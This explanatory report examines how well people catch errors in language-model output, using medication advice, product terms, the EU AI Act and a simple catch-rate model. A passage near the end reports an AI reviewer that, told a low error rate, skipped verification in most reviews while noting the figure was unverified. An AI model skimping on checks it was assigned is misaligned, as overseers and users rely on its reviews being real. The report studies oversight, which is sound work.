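# Human supervision of large language models: when it works, and why it fails when users do not know they are meant to check

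## What supervising a language model involves

A large language model is a computer program that learns the patterns of language from an enormous body of writing and produces text in reply to questions or instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products. Their output is often right but sometimes wrong, and many uses rely on a person to notice the errors. Human supervision means that a person reviews a model's output or proposed action and can correct or reject it before it has any effect. How well this works depends heavily on who the person is and whether they have been told to check.

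Suppose a patient who takes ramipril, a common blood-pressure tablet, has a sore back and wants to know whether she can safely take ibuprofen as well. She and a hospital pharmacist each ask the same chatbot, and both get the same answer, that occasional use is fine for most people. This is defensible as a general statement but bad advice for some patients. Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of people who take this kind of drug, especially if their kidneys are already weak or they also take a diuretic (a "water tablet").

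The pharmacist knows this before she reads the reply. She looks up the two drugs in an interaction database, checks the patient's latest kidney test, asks how long the patient will take the ibuprofen, and can stop the order if she finds a problem. The patient, who has a sore back, has only the reply to rely on.

The pharmacist is what this report calls a knowledgeable supervisor. She knows that the output needs review, knows the subject well enough to judge it, and has the time and authority to act. The review is also her job. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) notes that China's national standards name pharmacists as the primary reviewers of prescriptions. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (2026) recommends that the model screen for simple rule violations and that the pharmacist check its output, look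 for the complicated problems it missed, and take responsibility for the result.

There is plenty for her to catch. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, took the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025 and asked GPT-5 to report only major or contraindicated interactions. The model got no doses and no kidney function. It produced 726 alerts, about seven per patient. UpToDate, the reference database in the comparison, lists no interaction at all for 349 of those pairs, and puts another 297 in categories that call for monitoring or for nothing. Meanwhile the model missed 25 interactions that UpToDate considers serious enough to think about changing the treatment. (The paper's headline accuracy of 65.5% measures something narrower, namely how often the two systems agreed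 on "major" versus "contraindicated" among patients who had such an interaction.)

Ceylan and colleagues point out that UpToDate isn't a perfect standard, so some of these disagreements may come from errors in the database. Still, a pharmacist can work through seven alerts, dismiss most of them and look for the one that is missing, while a patient with the same list might stop taking a medicine she needs.

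Pharmacists working with a model can also do better than either alone. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), pharmacists reviewed 40 written cases containing 90 errors and other drug problems. Those working with the model were 32% more accurate at identifying the problems than those without it, and they also outperformed the model alone. But they detected only two-thirds of the problems that could have caused serious harm.

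On general questions, chatbots look much better. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (2026), answers to four patient questions about 20 cancer drugs averaged 92.7% accuracy for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini. But a patient who checks the first ten answers and finds nothing wrong reasonably learns to stop checking. According to *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, models do well on common drug interactions but fail on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training ended. A patient is unlikely to know when her question involves either.

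### Why fluent text can be false

A language model first learns which strings of words are likely, a stage called pretraining. It then uses those likelihoods to build a reply piece by piece. It doesn't look up facts unless the developer adds a search tool. It can therefore produce hallucinations, which are plausible outputs that are false or not supported by their source.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

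Their explanation goes through an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them. Any text generator doubles as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the generator must then err about twice as often as the sorter does:

error rate when generating ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting

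(This leaves out two correction terms, which are small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.) Correct spellings are easy to sort from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a sorter that hasn't learned the date can only guess, and the generator's error rate rises as a result. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of all birthday facts after pretraining, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

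Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem with the people who grade answers during training. They often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound sure.

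A model's fluency is a poor sign of its accuracy. It learns to write well from practically every sentence it trains on, but a particular fact may appear in its training data once or never, so its false answers can be as well written as its true ones. Trusting good prose makes some sense with human authors, since a person who writes knowledgeably about kidney function has usually studied it. People carry this habit over to models, where it is much less justified. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which people trusted answers more when they were longer or included phrases such as "I am sure", regardless of the answers' quality.

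People can agree with wrong answers more often than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed people answers to hard questions. When the answers came without sources or an explanation, people agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong, and they don't expect the result to generalize.

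*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. But their overconfidence also grew by 7 points, or by 14.1 if they saw the model's stated confidence as well.

Hallucinations have generally become less likely in newer models, but even leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

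### Who is "in the loop"

Developers and regulators often describe supervision as having a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorizes consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's input helps train the model. When applied to chatbots, the phrase can describe people in at least four different positions.

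One is the annotator who labels training data. Her work affects what the model later produces, but she never sees the reply about ibuprofen.

Another kind of supervisor is the person who must approve each output. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this role a gate because the process cannot produce a result without the human's contribution. A pharmacist is a gate if the hospital requires her signature before a prescription goes out. She is still a gate if she signs without reading, so a gate alone does not show that anyone checked the output.

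Baum and Laux use the term "switch" for a person who monitors a system and can step in. The system's outputs go out unless that person stops or changes them, whereas a gate holds them back until the person acts. Many writers call the switch arrangement "human on the loop", and the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list it as a separate approach.

The ordinary user can also be the last check. The patient approves nothing before the text appears on her screen, and nobody monitors it for her. But the text won't harm her unless she swallows the tablets, so she is a gate if taking the tablets counts as part of the process. Baum and Laux concede that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. A deployment can therefore be accurately described as having a human in the loop even though no one has agreed to check anything.

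Baum and Laux therefore treat the right causal position as typically necessary but not sufficient, because the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) go further and define oversight as a deliberate activity by people whom an organization has designated and trained. They warn that bad arrangements create an illusion of control, in which humans carry the responsibility but lack the agency to prevent harm. Under their definition, the patient is just reading and isn't overseeing anything.

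### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Checking an answer also involves more than one step. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes three things that studies often treat as one. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or need verification. Verification is checking the response against at least one other source, even if the check misses the error. Reliance is letting the response affect a decision, which is overreliance when the response is wrong.

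Any of these can occur without the others. The patient might doubt the reply and take the ibuprofen anyway because her back hurts. She might check the reply with a web search but miss the error because the page she finds repeats the same general advice, and end up more confident than before. Or she might ignore the reply because she distrusts all chatbots. She would then avoid the error without having found it, but she would have ignored a correct answer too.

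Blanchard and colleagues describe two routes to skepticism. A reader may notice something that seems wrong in the answer, such as a contradiction or a clash with what they already know, or may know that certain kinds of content, such as doses or citations, deserve care however good they look. Fluent errors tend not to seem wrong, so catching them depends heavily on knowing which kinds of content to check, which most patients have had no occasion to learn. People also seldom question whether a cooperative speaker is telling the truth unless something prompts them, and someone with a sore back is focused on completing a task.

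All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. If a warning makes people follow a chatbot less, a study that records only reliance can't show whether they became better at spotting errors or merely warier of everything it says.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary information. Researchers knew of it from aviation long before chatbots. It leads people to overlook problems that the system failed to flag and to act on its bad advice. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they held more favourable views of AI. In the strict sense, automation bias is more a hazard for the pharmacist, who may go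 with the chatbot even with the database entry open, than for the patient, who has only the chatbot and therefore no contrary information to discount.

### Four ways to fail as a supervisor

Suppose, then, that the reply about ibuprofen is wrong for this patient and she follows it. She could have failed to catch the error in any of four ways:

1. She does not know that a model wrote the text. It may have appeared on a pharmacy's website under the pharmacy's logo, or in a message from her brother.
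2. She knows that a model wrote it, but not that models make mistakes.
3. She knows that models make mistakes, but does not see that this answer needs a check, or that the check falls to her.
4. She knows all of this and lacks the means to judge the answer.

A person in any of the first three situations is an unaware user. The deployment depends on her checking the output, but she doesn't know that, or doesn't see that it applies to the case in front of her. Each situation calls for different help, and a label saying that a model wrote the text addresses the first but may do nothing for the others. Whether people know that models make errors depends partly on what they have heard. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who understand AI less are more receptive to it because they are more likely to see it as magical. They also note that companies advertise their products as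 reliable while posting disclaimers.

Failing to apply what one knows is harder to detect. Someone who has never checked a chatbot's answer can still say correctly on a survey that chatbots make mistakes. She may assume that the pharmacy has already vetted whatever appears on its website, or that such a specific answer must have a source.

Lacking the means to judge is a different problem, because more awareness doesn't solve it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores made people's trust better calibrated but didn't improve their decisions, because they could not tell right from wrong among answers with similar scores. The patient who doubts the reply about ibuprofen still doesn't know her kidney function. Professionals can also lack the means to judge. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription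 Review* describes pharmacists who face growing numbers of prescriptions in limited time. A pharmacist with no time to open the database is not much better placed than the patient to judge an answer about that prescription.

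## Who is told to check: product terms, on-screen notices and law

A patient who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen has probably already agreed to check the answer, because she accepted the terms of use. Most people accept these without reading them. The terms, the developers' usage policies, on-screen notices and the law are good evidence of who is supposed to catch a model's errors and whether anyone has told that person, but they are no evidence that the person checks.

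### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Users must evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it, "including using human review as appropriate". They also agree not to treat it as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are worded more strictly. Users should not rely on any output from Claude, or any action it takes on their behalf, without independently confirming its accuracy.

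Nobody could follow Anthropic's rule fully, since a person who confirmed every answer elsewhere would have little reason to ask the chatbot. In practice people check only some answers, and they need help choosing which. OpenAI leaves the choice to them with the words "as appropriate". Anthropic gives some guidance by warning that an answer may look accurate because it is detailed and specific, and still be materially wrong. This is more useful than "AI can make mistakes", but few people will find it. Anthropic prints its limits on liability in capitals "to make sure that you see it", while this warning appears in ordinary type seven sections earlier.

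OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 if a parent agrees, so the job of evaluating a medical answer can fall to a child. If the check fails, the user bears most of the cost. OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 or whatever the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, and Anthropic does the same with six months. (Both caps apply only as far as the law allows.)

Other companies' terms are similar. For *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues read the terms that EU consumers had to accept in November 2025 for ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. None of the six gave any assurance of accuracy. All made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs comply with the provider's rules on matters such as copyright and misinformation, but none explained how to do this. Pandit and colleagues point out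 that users can't inspect or adjust the model and can only reword the question and hope that helps. Google's terms also cover its other products, so someone who has had a Google account for years may start using Gemini without reading a contract about it.

The study also suggests that these documents are hard to read. Two researchers annotated each service's terms using the same list of 59 questions. In 57 cases only one of them reported a given detail, and in another 29 they reported different things. Copilot accounted for 24 of these discrepancies, and Le Chat, whose terms fit on one web page, for only two. If people who set out to study the terms disagree this often, we shouldn't expect ordinary users to understand them well.

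Pandit and colleagues argue that several of these clauses may be unfair under EU consumer law, though that is for regulators and courts to decide. The researchers looked only at the contracts, so a company might explain the user's responsibilities better in its help pages or on screen.

In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, argues that people have some responsibility to understand that the machine isn't their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser. That seems fair to users who have heard this before, but less fair to those whose only chance to learn it was a contract they didn't read.

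### When a professional must review the output

The developers do require expert review of some legal, medical and financial output, but mainly from people who build products or make decisions about others. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit anyone from building or offering a tool that gives other people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A pharmacy whose website chatbot advises customers on their tablets therefore needs a pharmacist. The patient who asks ChatGPT about her own tablets isn't offering a tool to anyone, so the rule does nothing for her. (The previous version, which Bloomberg Government quotes, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without such involvement, and left open who was advising whom.)

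OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement". It could mean that a pharmacist approves every reply, or that she approved the design a year ago and hasn't reviewed it since. OpenAI separately requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, law, credit and insurance, but it sets no other requirement for the reviewer.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much more specific. The current version takes effect on 12 November 2026 and covers individuals as well as businesses, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk. A qualified person with the authority to change a high-risk recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to evaluate output in that field, and a licence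 where the law requires one. The reviewer stays responsible for accuracy, and the individual must be told that AI was involved. This nearly describes a knowledgeable supervisor, but Anthropic doesn't require that the reviewer have enough time.

Anthropic's medical category includes diagnosing a condition and advising someone to start, stop or adjust a medicine. It excludes general information not applied to the individual's circumstances. In the ibuprofen case, if the pharmacy's chatbot asks about the patient's kidneys and then advises her against the tablets, that is a medical recommendation, which a pharmacist must review before the patient sees it. If the chatbot instead replies that occasional use is fine for most people, the pharmacy could plausibly class the reply as general information and send it unreviewed, even though this is the dangerous reply for her because it ignores her circumstances.

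The rule is also hard to apply when she asks Claude directly. She sees the reply as soon as Claude writes it, so no one can review it first. The policy binds her as a user, but it has no separate provision for people who ask about their own medicines.

An earlier revision of Anthropic's usage policy, described in its *Usage Policy Update*, limited the review and disclosure requirements to output that consumers see. The current version also covers decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan, even if the applicant never sees the model's output. Anthropic waives the review for certain decisions that are wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. This sensibly saves reviewers' time, since a mistaken refusal usually hurts the individual more than a mistaken approval.

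Businesses also accept a duty to check output in their contracts with AI providers. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the customer is solely responsible for evaluating output, again with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic's customer terms, as copied in a contract file from the reseller Carahsoft, also require the customer to notify its own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. If the pharmacy did this well, its customers would at least know that they were supposed to check. Businesses and professionals also have legal reasons to care about errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's advice, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that a model invented.

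### Notices on the screen and in the reply

A patient who never opens the terms may still notice a line of small print near the text box. In 2025 ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude and Gemini had similar lines. This general warning gives her the job of checking, whether or not she does it, but she has to work out which information is important and where to check it. She may not think a question about an everyday painkiller is important.

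A caution inside the reply would be harder to miss. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models include one in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They collected 500 medical questions of the kind patients type into search engines, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions. They submitted each item three times to every model they tested, all released between 2022 and 2025.

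For the medical questions, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For models that interpret images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

These figures depend on a narrow definition of a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues counted explicit statements that the model isn't a medical professional and that its reply is no substitute for medical advice, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They did not count suggestions to consult a physician. A reply that ended by telling the patient to ask her pharmacist before combining the two drugs would count as having no disclaimer, even though that advice is more useful to her because it gives her someone to check with. The audit is evidence that models have mostly stopped describing their own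 limits, but it doesn't show whether they have also stopped sending people to professionals.

The numbers are also less reliable than they look. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model for 2022, and the statistical trend for the medical questions rests on four yearly averages. The 2025 figure for images, 1.05%, is hard to reconcile with the results for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only for skin images, and for 3.1% of those. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average of the four models is about 10%. The decline at OpenAI is clear, with successive versions of GPT-4o going from disclaimers on 11.7% of mammograms in May 2024 to none by November, but Google's image models were an exception.

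Models rarely included a disclaimer in answers about medication, even at the start. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its replies about mental health but in 0.3% of those about medication safety and interactions. Across all models and years, the rate for medication questions was 2.5%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may be more cautious about emotionally sensitive subjects than about subjects where a factual error could cause physical harm.

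For images, the more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers. Warnings may therefore disappear just as people lose their own reasons for doubt, although a better model arguably needs fewer of them.

Sharma and colleagues tested the models through developer interfaces, so their figures don't cover the fixed lines of text that appear in the consumer apps. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and the companies that made them have since replaced them.

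### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does require organizations to assign oversight to suitable people, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and grading exams, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. Four of its articles bear on who checks:

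| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Ensure that staff know enough about AI, as far as they can (original wording, since amended) | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
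| Article 50 | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Inform people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates for high-risk systems come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to the listed uses, such as hiring, and the second to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also amended Article 4. The European Commission had proposed that governments encourage organizations to train their staff rather than require them to do so.

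Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes an overseer's job fairly well. The system's design must enable her to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable her to remain aware of automation bias, a term the Act uses.

Almost none of this applies to the patient at home. A general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system. The patient isn't a deployer either, because the EU AI Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so nobody has to train or support her. The original Article 4 covers staff and others who operate AI on an organization's behalf, not its customers. The Act does little even for a hospital pharmacist who uses a general chatbot at work. The hospital is then a deployer and Article 4 applies, but Articles 14 and 26 apply only if the system counts as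 high-risk.

That leaves Article 50, which requires that the patient be told she is dealing with AI. This addresses only the first of the four ways to fail as a supervisor, because it does not require telling her to check, and many people would take the notice "this is AI" as a recommendation.

Article 50 also requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The law thus accepts human review as a substitute for telling the reader. This is reasonable if the reviewer reads the text carefully, but otherwise the reader has neither a label nor a proper check.

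### Ben Green's objection and the case for oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that oversight rules can do harm even when the overseer is a trained official. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, for instance in criminal justice. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and they often make the decision worse when they override it.

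If this is right, the rules fail to protect people but make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When the decision turns out badly, the official takes the blame instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that built it.

Green was writing about governments, before the release of ChatGPT, but much of his argument also applies to consumer chatbots. In one respect it is stronger there, because Green's officials know they are supposed to be overseeing something, whereas the patient is responsible under a contract she hasn't read. But she has a stronger motive than the officials to get the answer right, because she will take the tablets herself.

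Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Those requirements include data quality, testing, accuracy and robustness, so oversight isn't meant to make up for a bad system. An overseer who catches only some of the remaining errors still makes the system safer, and may notice things about a case that were never in the data.

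I think the disagreement turns mostly on how institutions behave.

If agencies would adopt the same systems with or without an overseer, adding one is a modest gain. But if the promise of an overseer persuades them to adopt systems they would otherwise reject, Green is right and the rule could leave people worse off. Evidence that people are poor at oversight doesn't show which of these happens.

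Green would keep human oversight but require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that empirical evidence shows people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case and reject it. The AI Act requires less. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent and trained, but neither it nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors they must catch.

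A test of this kind wouldn't be hard to design. A hospital could plant errors in some of a model's answers, give the whole batch to its pharmacists, and count how many errors they catch and how many correct answers they reject. The second count matters because a pharmacist who rejected everything would catch every error. Someone would also have to set a pass mark and decide, for instance, whether it is good enough to catch two-thirds of the most serious problems, as the pharmacists with written cases did. A developer could run the same test on ordinary users before relying on them as the last check, but Article 50 doesn't require this.

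## A simple model of when checking removes errors

If a hospital tests its pharmacists with planted errors and they catch half of them, it still doesn't know what to fix. The pharmacists may have read some answers without suspecting anything, or suspected an error and had no time to look it up, or looked it up and still missed it. A simple model can separate these possibilities. The one below is only an illustration devised for this report, with made-up numbers.

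### Four steps to catching an error

To remove an error from an answer, a person has to see that the answer needs a check, make the check, find the error, and correct it before it has any effect. (Seeing the need is skepticism, and making the check is verification, whether or not it finds the error.) The catch rate, s, is the product of four probabilities:

s = P(sees the need) × P(makes the check) × P(finds the error) × P(corrects it)

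Each probability applies only to the errors that reached that step. If a share e of the model's answers are wrong, the share still wrong after the person has finished is

errors left = e × (1 − s)

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same formula for the errors a worker misses, but with a single detection probability instead of four steps.

Take a model that gets 10% of its answers wrong:

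| Who checks | Sees the need | Makes the check | Finds the error | Corrects it | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 51% | 4.9% |
| Unaware user | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| The same user with more awareness | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| The same user with more skill | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| The same user with both | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 26.6% | 7.3% |

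The specialist does well at every step, but a few errors get past her each time, so she still misses about half of them. Real professionals may do worse. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

The unaware user catches about one error in 28. A perfect warning label might make her as alert as the specialist, which would triple her catch rate. But 8.9% of the answers she ends up with would still be wrong, because she would check only half the time and find only 30% of the errors when she did. Making her aware removes 0.8 percentage points of error and teaching her the subject removes 0.5, but doing both removes 2.3, so it makes little sense to fund one and neglect the other.

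The catch rate also can't exceed the probability of the least likely step. If a user finds 30% of the errors she looks for, warnings can't raise her catch rate above 30%.

It may seem odd to count correction as a separate step, since anyone who finds an error would surely fix it. But in *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with the help of an AI panel whose output contained planted errors. They agreed with the planted errors much less than with the correct output, so they often noticed that something was off. Yet they revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, which is hardly a difference. (This isn't a clean measure of correction, since an expert whose own rating was already right had nothing to revise.)

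### Corrections that make things worse

A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells another patient that she can take ibuprofen for two days, and the pharmacist misreads her kidney test and forbids it. If this happens to a share f of the right answers, then

total error = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the pharmacist corrects half the model's errors but changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, she removes five errors from every hundred answers and adds 2.7, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.7%. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, she removes one error and adds almost three, so the error rate rises from 2% to 3.9%. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the second model makes only two errors for her to correct, and she still spoils 3% of its 98 right answers.

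Review reduces the number of errors only if e is greater than f ÷ (s + f), which is 5.7% for this pharmacist. In these terms, Ben Green's complaint that officials often make things worse when they override an algorithm means that e is often below the threshold for those officials. A hospital also can't test its reviewers once and assume they will always be useful, because a reviewer who reduced errors with last year's model may add them with this year's if the new model's error rate is below the threshold.

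Users who wrongly suspect a correct answer will not necessarily replace it with a wrong one. A pharmacist who checks such an answer in a database will usually find that it was right and leave it alone, losing only a few minutes. Users are more likely to introduce errors when they override the model on instinct or check it against a less reliable source.

### When a check is worth the trouble

Checking takes time, so people have to decide which answers are worth it. A check pays when

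believed chance of an error × loss if it gets through × chance of finding it > cost of checking

Suppose an unnoticed error would be as bad for the patient as losing ten hours, and a five-minute search would find half of all errors. If she thinks 10% of such answers are wrong, she can expect the search to save her the equivalent of 30 minutes (0.1 × 600 × 0.5), so it is worth doing. If she thinks 1% are wrong, the expected saving is only three minutes, so it is sensible to skip the search.

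She decides whether to check based on the error rate she believes, not the true one. If the true rate is 10%, she skips a check that would have been worth six times the effort, and she will do the same tomorrow unless she happens to notice the harm. Not checking is the right choice given what she believes, so skipping the check doesn't make her lazy.

People seem to reason roughly like this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of the participants said they decided whether to verify an answer by considering what might happen if it were wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that reliance also depends on how likely people think they are to be right themselves. This could stop someone checking even when the stakes are high. For example, a patient who assumes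 she can't judge a medical answer will put her chance of finding an error near zero, so checking will seem pointless to her.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this decision in more detail for employees. In the model, a worker who detects an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail too, so people who are bad at the task gain less from finding errors in it. The model also separates the worker's loss from the institution's. An error that leads to a lawsuit against a hospital may mean only an awkward conversation for the pharmacist, so she may check less than the hospital would like without being irrational or biased. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding workers for checking reduces this problem where the employer can observe the checking. The patient at home bears the loss herself, so if she checks too little, it is more likely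 because she is wrong about the error rate.

It is hard to estimate the error rate accurately from experience. By the standard formula, which Lijo uses, someone who checks k answers and finds no errors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). A patient who has checked ten answers and found nothing wrong can therefore rule out only error rates above 26%, though she probably thinks she has learned much more.

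Lijo also works out how long a sensible person should keep checking if each extra minute finds fewer errors than the last. In the main example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, while an error that gets through leads to ten hours of lost time. The best policy is then to check until only 0.85% of answers would go out with an undetected error. This takes about 12 minutes per answer if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and about four if it is wrong 2% of the time. Because the final error rate is the same in both cases, the better model saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

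Checking stops being worthwhile only when the model's error rate drops below 0.85%. But to know that a model is this accurate, someone would have to check 352 answers of the same kind and find no errors.

Making errors faster to find is a more direct way to get more accurate work, because it gives people reason to look for more of them. This is one argument for putting sources beside each claim. Blanchard and colleagues note that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to check.

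Trusting a model too much also loses more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, a person who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses about 33 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A person who believes it is ten times its true value loses seven minutes. These figures depend on how quickly we assume checking finds errors, but under any such assumption, a worker who trusts the model too much never checks more than a well-informed one.

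Lijo's only experiment used an AI model as the checker, so it is weak evidence about people. The AI reviewed financial briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When Lijo gave it the true rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. Adding an instruction to treat such claims as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

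### Rare errors and Bainbridge's ironies

Even someone who has decided to check may stop paying attention if errors are rare. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. It observed that engineers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

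Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She also thought operators wouldn't monitor a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

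Taking over is hard too, because people lose skills that they don't practise. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

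Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously, which fluent language models seldom do.

Her half-hour limit doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, because a control-room operator watches dials for hours, while a chatbot user chooses when to ask a question and reads one answer at a time. A closer comparison comes from studies of people who search a series of images for a rare target, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in a scan. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that people who miss about 10% of targets when targets are common can miss 30 to 40% when targets are rare, even if nothing else changes.

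Caruso and colleagues combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. When targets became rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell a target from everything else hardly changed. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for novices. The true effect may be somewhat weaker, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts, a common sign that journals favored striking results.

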